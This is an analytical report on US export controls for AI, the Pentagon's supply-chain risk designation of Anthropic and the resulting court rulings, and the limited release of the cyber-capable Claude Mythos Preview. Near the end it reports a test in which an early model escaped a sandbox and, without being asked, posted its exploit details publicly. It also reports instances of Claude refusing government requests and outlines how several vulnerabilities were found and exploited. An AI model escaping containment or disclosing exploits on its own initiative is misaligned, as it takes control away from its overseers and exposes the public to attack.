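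This defence suits the 2023 order better than the Diffusion Rule. The order required developers of models above the threshold to submit test results, which could show whether a model was dangerous, while under the rule, exceeding the threshold was enough to make an export licence hard to get for most of the world. BIS acknowledged that better measures might appear and said it would consider them. It could also have lowered the threshold as algorithms improved, but that would have covered more harmless models as well as dangerous ones.

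### How the rule ended

On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to start complying, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce it. Commerce called the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive". According to Morrison Foerster, chip and AI companies and some US allies had protested against the rule.

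The announcement did not repeal the rule. Commerce published two versions of the announcement. One described the rescission as "announced" and the other as "initiated". The difference came up in a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked GAO whether Commerce should have submitted the rescission to Congress. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), published on 12 May, GAO found that Commerce had only begun rescinding the rule, which remained legally in effect. It also found that Commerce's decision to stop enforcing the rule was itself a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress.

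BIS sent a final rule on "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House for review on 26 February 2026, then withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS had earlier described the rulemaking as rescinding parts of the Diffusion Rule and replacing it with a simpler framework.

ECCN 4E091 was therefore still in the regulations on 12 June 2026, when Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That order to a single company was the first export control the government enforced on a model.

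In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the regulations that implemented the Diffusion Rule. It did so in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on the 19th. According to Morrison Foerster, a few parts survived, including a licence exception for chip manufacturing, but ECCN 4E091 did not. Some commentators date the rescission to January 2025, probably because they confuse the Diffusion Rule with the executive order that Trump revoked that month. Revoking the order did not end the rule, which rested on ECRA.

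The November rule's new controls are about chips. It requires a licence for data centres that serve companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country if they have more than 12 million units of processing performance, roughly 760 H100s. The limit also applies to groups of linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading the chips over several sites. BIS exempted computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies.

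The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wants to stop companies in these countries from renting American chips to train or run advanced models. But its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), refers only to remote access to chips and servers, and the rule's summary contains no licence requirement for using a model that an American developer hosts. The new control therefore covers a Chinese company that rents a thousand H100s in Malaysia to run its own model. BIS did not address the case where the same company uses American chips indirectly, by sending questions over the internet to a model hosted by its American developer.

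## Anthropic's usage limits and the Pentagon's supply-chain risk designation

The Diffusion Rule would have limited who could obtain American models, whereas in early 2026 the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's limits on how the military could use Claude. After months of negotiation, the government designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes. The designation is a finding that a supplier endangers national security. A federal court in California struck down one designation in August as unconstitutional retaliation, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September.

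### The two red lines

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin recounts the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Many government users worked with Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers.

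Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its terms for the public. They permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. They always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare". These were the company's red lines, meaning uses it would not permit for any customer.

Anthropic worded the limits slightly differently in public. Its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) lists "the mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons". A fully autonomous weapon would select a target, decide that the conditions for an attack were met, and strike, all without human involvement. According to DW, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected to AI powering deadly weapons without a human in ultimate control. His objection does not rule out weapons that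 a person supervises.

Amodei gave different reasons for the limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. His objection to autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. In Anthropic's statement of 26 February, he wrote that such weapons need guardrails "which don't exist today", and that the Pentagon had not accepted an offer of joint research to make them more reliable. Better models could eventually remove this objection but would add to his concern about surveillance, because he thought AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also warned officials that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

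### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a military AI platform. Officials told the company to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two red lines.

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, extended the demand to every supplier. He instructed his department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. The clause lets the military use a model for anything the law allows, and the supplier cannot add further limits. The Pentagon's own lawyers make the first judgment about what is lawful.

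Amodei negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from 4 December to 4 March. Lin found the exchanges respectful. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

The two sides disagree about a meeting on 4 December. Michael later declared that Anthropic's leaders had told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to a red line, which he described as a demand for an "approval role" in military operations. Lin saw an offer to make exceptions to the usage policy, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions. Both readings are understandable, because the company was being flexible by offering exceptions, but an officer who had to call for one during an operation would still need its approval.

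### From the ultimatum to the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon or any other agency.

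Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies to meet national defence needs. He said he might declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, attended the meeting and described the threat in a court declaration. The government did not dispute her account.

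Lin thought the two threats contradicted each other, because the Defense Production Act would have treated Anthropic as essential and the designation treated it as a danger. A government can depend on a product and distrust its maker, but it is harder to see why officials who feared sabotage by Anthropic would consider forcing it to keep supplying them.

On 26 February Amodei publicly refused, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The government's response took less than a week:

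- **27 February, 3:47 p.m.** President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and accused it of trying to "strong-arm" the military.
- **A little over an hour later.** Hegseth announced that he was directing the designation. He also barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic".
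- **2 March.** Michael completed a four-page memorandum on the risk. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and complained of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".
- **3 March.** Hegseth signed the formal determination.
- **4 March.** Anthropic received notice of it. The same day Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

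The Pentagon's chief information officer then told the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies had already begun to stop using Claude. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about the designation, and the company estimated that the measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if they lasted.

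### What each measure barred

Congress wrote the older of the two statutes, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in response to fears of tampering with the computer systems the Pentagon buys. It lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used to gather intelligence, command forces, or operate weapons. The law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage such a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it.

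The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Agency heads can use it to keep a supplier out of their information technology more generally. Its definition of supply-chain risk is also broader, covering "any person" rather than just an adversary, as in § 3252, and attempts to "otherwise manipulate" a product as well as sabotage. Under both laws, the official must find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

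The president's order and Hegseth's announcement went further than either statute:

| Measure | What it barred | Outcome in court |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order of 27 February | All federal use of Anthropic's technology, after a phase-out for some agencies | Lin blocked agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's ban of 27 February | Any business between Anthropic and companies that work with the military, even on civilian projects | Lin found it unlawful; the government conceded that no statute authorised it |
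| § 3252 designation | Anthropic's products in the Pentagon's national security systems, whether from Anthropic or a contractor | Lin struck it down |
| § 4713 designation | Claude in the Pentagon's information systems, including through contractors working for the department | The appeals court upheld it; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges to measures taken under the 2018 Act go directly to the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (D.C. Circuit). It challenged the other three measures before Judge Lin in San Francisco.

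### The California ruling

Lin suspended the three measures on 26 March and, on 27 August, ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Her main finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech. She cited the two announcements' attacks on Anthropic's "arrogance", ideology and rhetoric. Michael's memorandum also listed the company's statements to the press among the reasons it had become a greater risk. Nobody in the government had recorded any concern about Anthropic as a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

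The government replied that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused the contract quietly. Lin rejected this for two reasons. Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company high security clearances. Government lawyers had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said, which Lin took as a concession that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have protected the company.

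Lin's evidence of hostility is strong, but the timing is less conclusive than she suggests. Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms and publicly criticised them in the same statement, so the punishment the next day could have been a response to either the refusal or the criticism. The case for retaliation is clearest for Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing any business with Anthropic, since a dispute over how the Pentagon uses Claude is no reason to stop an aircraft maker from using Claude in its civilian work.

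The government also changed its account of the danger. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. Anthropic answered with evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The installed model does not change, and Anthropic can replace it only by supplying a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving it. A week later Michael had dropped the shutdown claim and wrote only about updates. By the summer the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. They accepted that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and based their case on a loss of trust in the company.

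Lin held that Congress had aimed § 3252 at covert acts by hostile parties, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on a contract term. Lin also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. He did not explain to Congress which milder measures he had considered, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, although the rules assigned it to the under secretary for intelligence. Finally, Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process by giving it no chance to answer the allegations before acting on them.

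Anthropic lost its claim that the president's order violated the separation of powers. MeriTalk noted that Judge Lin also left the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier by lawful means. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal.

### The appeals court ruling

The D.C. Circuit was less receptive from the start. On 8 April, Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while they considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the panel weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during an active conflict.

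On 25 September the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Henderson dissented. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk, and gave three reasons:

- Anthropic trains Claude not to perform certain tasks.
- These restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked on more than one occasion.
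- A dispute had arisen over whether Anthropic's contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation overseas.

Together, the majority concluded, these facts left the Pentagon "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended".

This argument does not require Anthropic to have any access to Claude after delivery. Lin had focused on whether the company could interfere with an installed model, and the evidence showed that it could not. Katsas focused on training. If Anthropic has trained a model to refuse some kinds of request, the model will still refuse them on a military network without any further action by the company.

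Much of the majority's evidence came from Anthropic's descriptions of its own safety work. Katsas quoted Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, on the "constitution" that Anthropic trains Claude to follow, and Amodei on the "identity, character, values, and personality" this training is meant to produce. Anthropic presents these methods as a reason to trust Claude, but the majority concluded from them that a private company had shaped how the model would respond to the military's requests.

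The other two reasons seem to have weaker factual support in Lin's account. She described one case in which Claude refused government requests, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to solve the problem. The dispute over the military operation began when an unnamed Anthropic executive questioned a use of Claude while talking with a software vendor. Anthropic did nothing to stop that use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to it. These incidents could justify a question about reliability, but they are weak evidence of a threat to national security.

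The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. On due process, it found that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and then given it a fair chance to contest the decision. The 2018 Act allows an agency to delay notice for urgent national security reasons.

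At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that Hegseth was legally obliged to look for a less intrusive measure. He said the government could simply not buy Claude if the model did not meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Henderson dissented because she thought Anthropic's conduct did not meet the Act's definition of a supply-chain risk. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that she argued it did, but that was the majority's position, and the Clearinghouse's summary probably omits a "not" by mistake.

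The case for the narrower reading is that the definition begins with sabotage and malicious functions. If "otherwise manipulate" means something similar, it does not cover a supplier that openly tells its customer what a product will refuse to do. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling and that Congress's own statements about the law describe a different kind of threat. The majority can reply that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018, eight years after it used "an adversary" in the Pentagon's own statute.

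Because of that difference in wording, the two courts could disagree about Anthropic without contradicting each other on supply-chain law. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) quotes the government making a similar point to the D.C. Circuit after Lin's ruling, when it called the designations "distinct agency actions". The conflict over free speech is harder to reconcile, because Hegseth made both determinations on the same day and for the same reasons.

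### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case before the same panel or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the company accused the majority of giving the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with Lin's.

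The court had not decided on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse found three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. The § 4713 designation remains in force for now.

CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves other contractors unsure of their status. Fifteen groups filed briefs for Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, including retired military officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. One person, a fellow at the America First Policy Institute,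 filed a brief for the government.

### What other suppliers accepted

Anthropic was one of four companies the Pentagon commissioned in 2025 to supply AI models. The others, according to DW, were OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised its concerns, implying that they would accept "all lawful uses", but he made this claim while negotiating and did not cite their contracts.

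OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", so OpenAI may have kept some technical control over how the military used its models. Hegseth's January instruction also applied to this contract, which suggests that OpenAI accepted "any lawful use" and relied on the safety layer for protection. Lin's ruling does not give the agreement's terms.

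In an internal message that leaked to the press, Amodei called the safety layer "safety theater" and said that much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon had said about it was untrue. He later apologised for the message, which Anthropic said he had written within hours of the announcements by Trump and Hegseth. His description is poor evidence of what the contract contains, because he was angry and a rival, but it does identify the practical difference between the two approaches. A written prohibition tells the customer what it may not do, while a technical safeguard works only if it can detect the forbidden use when it happens.

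### Who should decide

The Pentagon's strongest argument concerns accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law on surveillance or weapons, but the public has no say in a company's terms of service. An aircraft manufacturer does not choose the missions its planes fly. Phrases such as "mass surveillance" and "fully autonomous" are also imprecise, and a commander cannot wait for a supplier to interpret them during a battle. Anthropic says it accepts much of this. It wrote in early March that operational decisions belong to the military, and that its exceptions concern only "high-level usage areas". But someone must still decide whether a particular operation falls inside one of those areas, and the contract gave Anthropic a reason to have an opinion on that decision.

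Anthropic's case rests on a seller's freedom to refuse a sale. A company that knows how its model fails may reasonably decline to supply it for killing people without human supervision, just as an engineer may refuse to certify an unsafe bridge. It may also decline on moral grounds. A promise to obey the law is little reassurance where the law has not caught up with the technology, as Amodei argued about surveillance. The Pentagon had other suppliers, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch.

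These positions are mostly compatible, because Anthropic can refuse to sell a model without usage limits and the Pentagon can refuse to buy one with limits it dislikes. If the Pentagon will not accept the limits in its own contracts, it also has a fair reason to keep Claude out of software that contractors build for it. It could probably have done this through ordinary procurement rules, as Lin suggested, without using a law about sabotage. The argument about accountability does not support Hegseth's wider attempt to cut Anthropic off from every company that works with the military.

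The red lines gave Anthropic less power than either side implied. The usage policy for military work was purely contractual. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or enforce the policy by technical means, so it might never have known if an official had used Claude for mass surveillance and the model had complied.

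## Claude Mythos Preview: a model its developer withheld from the public

On 7 April 2026, while Anthropic was suing to overturn the Pentagon's designation, it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to sell to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) presented the model as a sign that AI models can "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". The company said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It warned that such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to developers who would not release them safely, and that the damage to economies, public safety and national security could be severe.

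Anthropic wrote that abilities like the model's, without safeguards, could "empower adversaries of the United States and its allies", but it did not call the model a weapon. It had discussed the model with US officials but presented the decision to withhold it as its own.

Some legal commentary confuses Mythos Preview with two later models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June. Anthropic describes these two as the same underlying model. Fable 5 was the public version and had stricter safeguards. The Commerce Department's order of 12 June named Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

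### Project Glasswing

Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. The eleven outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

Partners could use the model only for defensive security work, such as scanning their own code or testing their networks by attacking them. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. After the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's best public model.

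Anthropic's classifiers monitored requests for misuse but did not block them, to avoid interrupting the partners' work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview sorts cyber requests into three groups: requests that are almost never innocent, such as building a computer worm; requests that have some innocent uses but high potential for harm, such as writing exploits; and requests that are usually innocent, such as looking for flaws. For a general release, Anthropic planned to block requests to build worms and most requests to write exploits.

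Anthropic withheld the model from the public to give defenders a head start. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared it to fuzzers, programs that feed software huge amounts of random input to make it crash. Fuzzers did help attackers, as security specialists had feared, but defenders now rely on them. The Anthropic researchers expected language models to favour defenders eventually too, after a transition that might be "tumultuous".

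On 2 June, Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing by about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It predicted that many rivals would have comparable models within six to 12 months. In October it moved Glasswing's members into a larger vetting scheme with three tiers of access, similar in design to OpenAI's Daybreak.

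### What Anthropic tested

Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. They then started separate copies of the model on the most promising files, with little more than a request to find a vulnerability. Each copy read the code, ran the program to check its guesses, and wrote a report. A final copy judged whether each reported flaw was real and important.

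A search of the operating system OpenBSD took about a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. It produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let anyone crash a machine over the internet. When two computers exchange data, OpenBSD keeps a list of gaps, the stretches of data that the other side has not yet confirmed receiving. It checked the end of each newly confirmed stretch but not the start. An attacker could therefore send a start number about 2³¹ away from any real one, far enough for the 32-bit arithmetic to overflow. OpenBSD's checks would then place the number both below the gap and above everything confirmed so far. OpenBSD would delete the only gap on its list, try to attach a new one to the entry it had just deleted, and crash.

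Mythos Preview found a simpler and more dangerous flaw, 17 years old, in FreeBSD, another operating system. The flawed code copied up to 400 bytes from a network message into a space with room for 96. The model wrote an exploit that gave a stranger on the internet full control of an affected server. The attack code was too long for one message, so the model split it across six.

These examples were among the few Anthropic could describe, because developers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the flaws. Human contractors had checked 198 reports by then and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of them. The claim of thousands of serious flaws was therefore an extrapolation from a small sample. For some of the undisclosed flaws and exploits, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from a document. When Anthropic releases the document,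 anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company wrote it in April.

The largest improvement was in writing exploits. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. According to the system card, the test left out the browser's sandbox and other defences, and nearly every success used the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models.

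Mythos Preview found flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not turned any of them into a working remote attack. It could take over a Linux machine only if it already had access to an account on that machine.

The system card also describes a danger from the model's own conduct. A tester told an early version to escape from a locked-down computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. It succeeded, then posted details of its exploit on several obscure public websites without being asked. It did not gain access to its own weights. Anthropic called the finished model its best aligned so far, but thought it probably also posed the greatest alignment risk, because people would trust a more capable model with more responsibility. The company urged partners not to use the model where a reckless action would be hard to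 reverse.

### A decision outside the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview. The policy, published in September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, and linked stricter levels to capability thresholds.

Anthropic activated the third level, ASL-3, for the first time in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. A model crosses the ASL-3 threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed this threshold, but could no longer rule it out. It added classifiers to block dangerous requests and tightened security around the model's weights, then sold access to the public.

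Version 3.0 of the policy, adopted in February 2026, stopped using the safety levels as names for thresholds. Anthropic still uses them to describe sets of safeguards, but now publishes regular reports on the overall risk from its models. Mythos Preview was the first model it assessed this way, under version 3.0 and a small April update, 3.1. The system card covers four risks:

| Risk | Anthropic's conclusion |
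|---|---|
| Help with known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible, with safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 |
| Help with new chemical and biological weapons | Low, even if Anthropic released the model to everyone |
| Harmful actions by the model itself | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| AI that dramatically speeds up research | Threshold not crossed, though Anthropic was less confident than before |

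Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) had no threshold for cyberattacks, the danger the company publicised most. The system card states that the decision to withhold Mythos Preview did not come from RSP requirements, so Anthropic could have sold the model without breaking its own rules. OpenAI did roughly the reverse in September, when it gave Astra the top rating on its scale and released it anyway. In both cases, the company's judgement of its safeguards decided who got the model.

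### From reported flaws to patches

By 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical. Cloudflare, which runs much of the web's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

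Most of the partners' results are impossible for outsiders to check. Anthropic's separate scan of open-source software left a better public record. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied some of the May figures to a security mailing list, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated the dashboard:

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
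|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by people | 1,752, all rated high or critical by the model | 6,376, of all severities |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (90.6%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The November figures include flaws found by other Claude models, so they do not measure Mythos Preview alone. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without the outside check. Still, independent security firms did most of the checking and confirmed a high share of what they examined. This suggests that false alarms, the usual complaint about automated scanners, were not the main problem.

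The severity of the flaws is more doubtful, since reviewers confirmed a high or critical rating for only 62.4 per cent of those in the May sample. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), written for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, examined the public ledger nearly five months into the project. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, compared with 51.3 per cent for the maintainers. Garrity also found 202 fixed flaws in the ledger, while the dashboard showed 421.

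The low number of patches is weaker evidence against the model, because many open-source maintainers are volunteers and some asked Anthropic to slow down. But it complicates the case for giving defenders a head start, since any flaws they know about but haven't fixed will still be there when attackers get a similar model.

### Outside tests

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview in April. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73 per cent of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model had solved any tasks at that level before April 2025. AISI also tested it on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

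The testers gave the model access to the network at the start. Nobody was defending the network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended businesses once inside their networks, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model at first failed Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems, but later completed it in three of ten attempts.

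The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit writing, into a single index. Its *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. Some people had judged the two models equal, partly because they relied on tests of an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

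Epoch was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better than older models at finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities published by 21 large organisations rose 142 per cent above the 2025 average in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic was also giving out up to $100 million in credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for as much searching. Epoch thought Mythos Preview's advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws mattered than in finding them.

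Mythos Preview's results were disappointing in one test on curl, a data transfer tool that developers had already scanned with several AI systems. Curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, reported in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that the model found one minor vulnerability. Its other four findings were false alarms, though by Garrity's account one of them was an ordinary bug. Stenberg saw no sign that Mythos Preview did better than earlier tools.

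SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a community effort found 18 flaws in curl after the Mythos scan, including one that had been in the code for 25 years. None was rated above medium severity. The scan's result therefore can't be explained by curl having few flaws left to find. A single scan of one project is little evidence of the model's average performance, but this one does count against the idea that Mythos Preview finds every flaw.

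### Finding the same flaws with smaller models

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort, the founder of the security company AISLE, tried Anthropic's best examples on small, cheap models, most of them open-weight. He gave eight models the faulty FreeBSD function on its own, explained where its data came from, and asked them to assess it. All eight spotted the flaw, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens. Only one fully worked out the OpenBSD flaw, which depends on an arithmetic overflow.

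Fort had already done the hardest part of the search by choosing which function the models would examine. When he gave six of the models the corrected FreeBSD code, most still reported a flaw, and only one was right in all three runs. A scanner with that error rate would produce many false alarms. None of the models built a working exploit. They proposed plausible ways to fit the attack into the space available, but nobody ran the proposed attacks. Fort acknowledged that his experiment did not show that open models could find and attack the flaw on their own.

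Fort then tried a fairer version in *System Over Model*. A simple program sent every source file in the FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 in total, to GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model. Hundreds of findings passed the program's own checks. Fort's team reviewed the top 30 to 40 with the help of stronger coding assistants and found several real bugs, including a memory error about 26 years old whose severity FreeBSD had yet to determine. This work and a scan of OpenBSD together cost under $100 in model usage.

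This is much better evidence that cheap models can find unknown flaws in a large codebase. It does not show that they find as many flaws as Mythos Preview does, or that the flaws they find are as serious. The program also missed some of the OpenSSL flaws that AISLE's more elaborate system had found earlier. AISLE sells that system, so it benefits from the conclusion that the system matters more than the model.

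Two academic papers differ on how well other models can find flaws linked to Mythos Preview. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave models the file containing each of six such flaws, without identifying the function. Claude Opus 4.7 found the FreeBSD flaw once and none of the others, and the open-weight Kimi K2 found none. *Code-Augur* (2026) describes a more elaborate system for directing a model's search. Using the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro, the system took 2.25 hours and $1.39 to find a flaw in the cryptography library wolfSSL that Mythos Preview had reported. This was a single flaw that the researchers already knew existed, and looking for a known flaw in a known project is easier than deciding which of a thousand projects to search. The price also leaves out the searches that would have found nothing.

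Together these experiments weaken the claim that finding flaws required Mythos Preview, but they provide much less evidence about exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) states that the model's ability to build complete attacks was a primary reason for limiting its release. The April announcement gave more prominence to the thousands of flaws, so Anthropic is partly responsible for critics testing its claims about finding flaws, the weaker half of its case.

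### Warning or marketing

Stenberg called the announcement "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called Glasswing a "fantastic PR move", denied that Mythos found flaws better than other models, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it would not explain. OpenAI had faced the same charge over GPT-2 in 2019.

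The accusation that Anthropic wants rules that favour established companies is older than Mythos Preview. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, said the company was using fear to pursue regulatory capture, meaning regulation shaped for its own benefit at the expense of startups. A month later Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, similarly accused it of trying to regulate open-weight models out of existence. Fort has a more practical worry. If people believe that only a restricted model can do this work, they may put off using the tools they already have, leaving a critical defence available only through one company's API.

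The April announcement gives this accusation limited support. Anthropic offered to help governments assess the risks and suggested that an independent body might eventually take over the security work, but it did not ask for a licensing system. Still, a company gains influence by choosing which software makers get the best security tool, whether or not it wants new rules.

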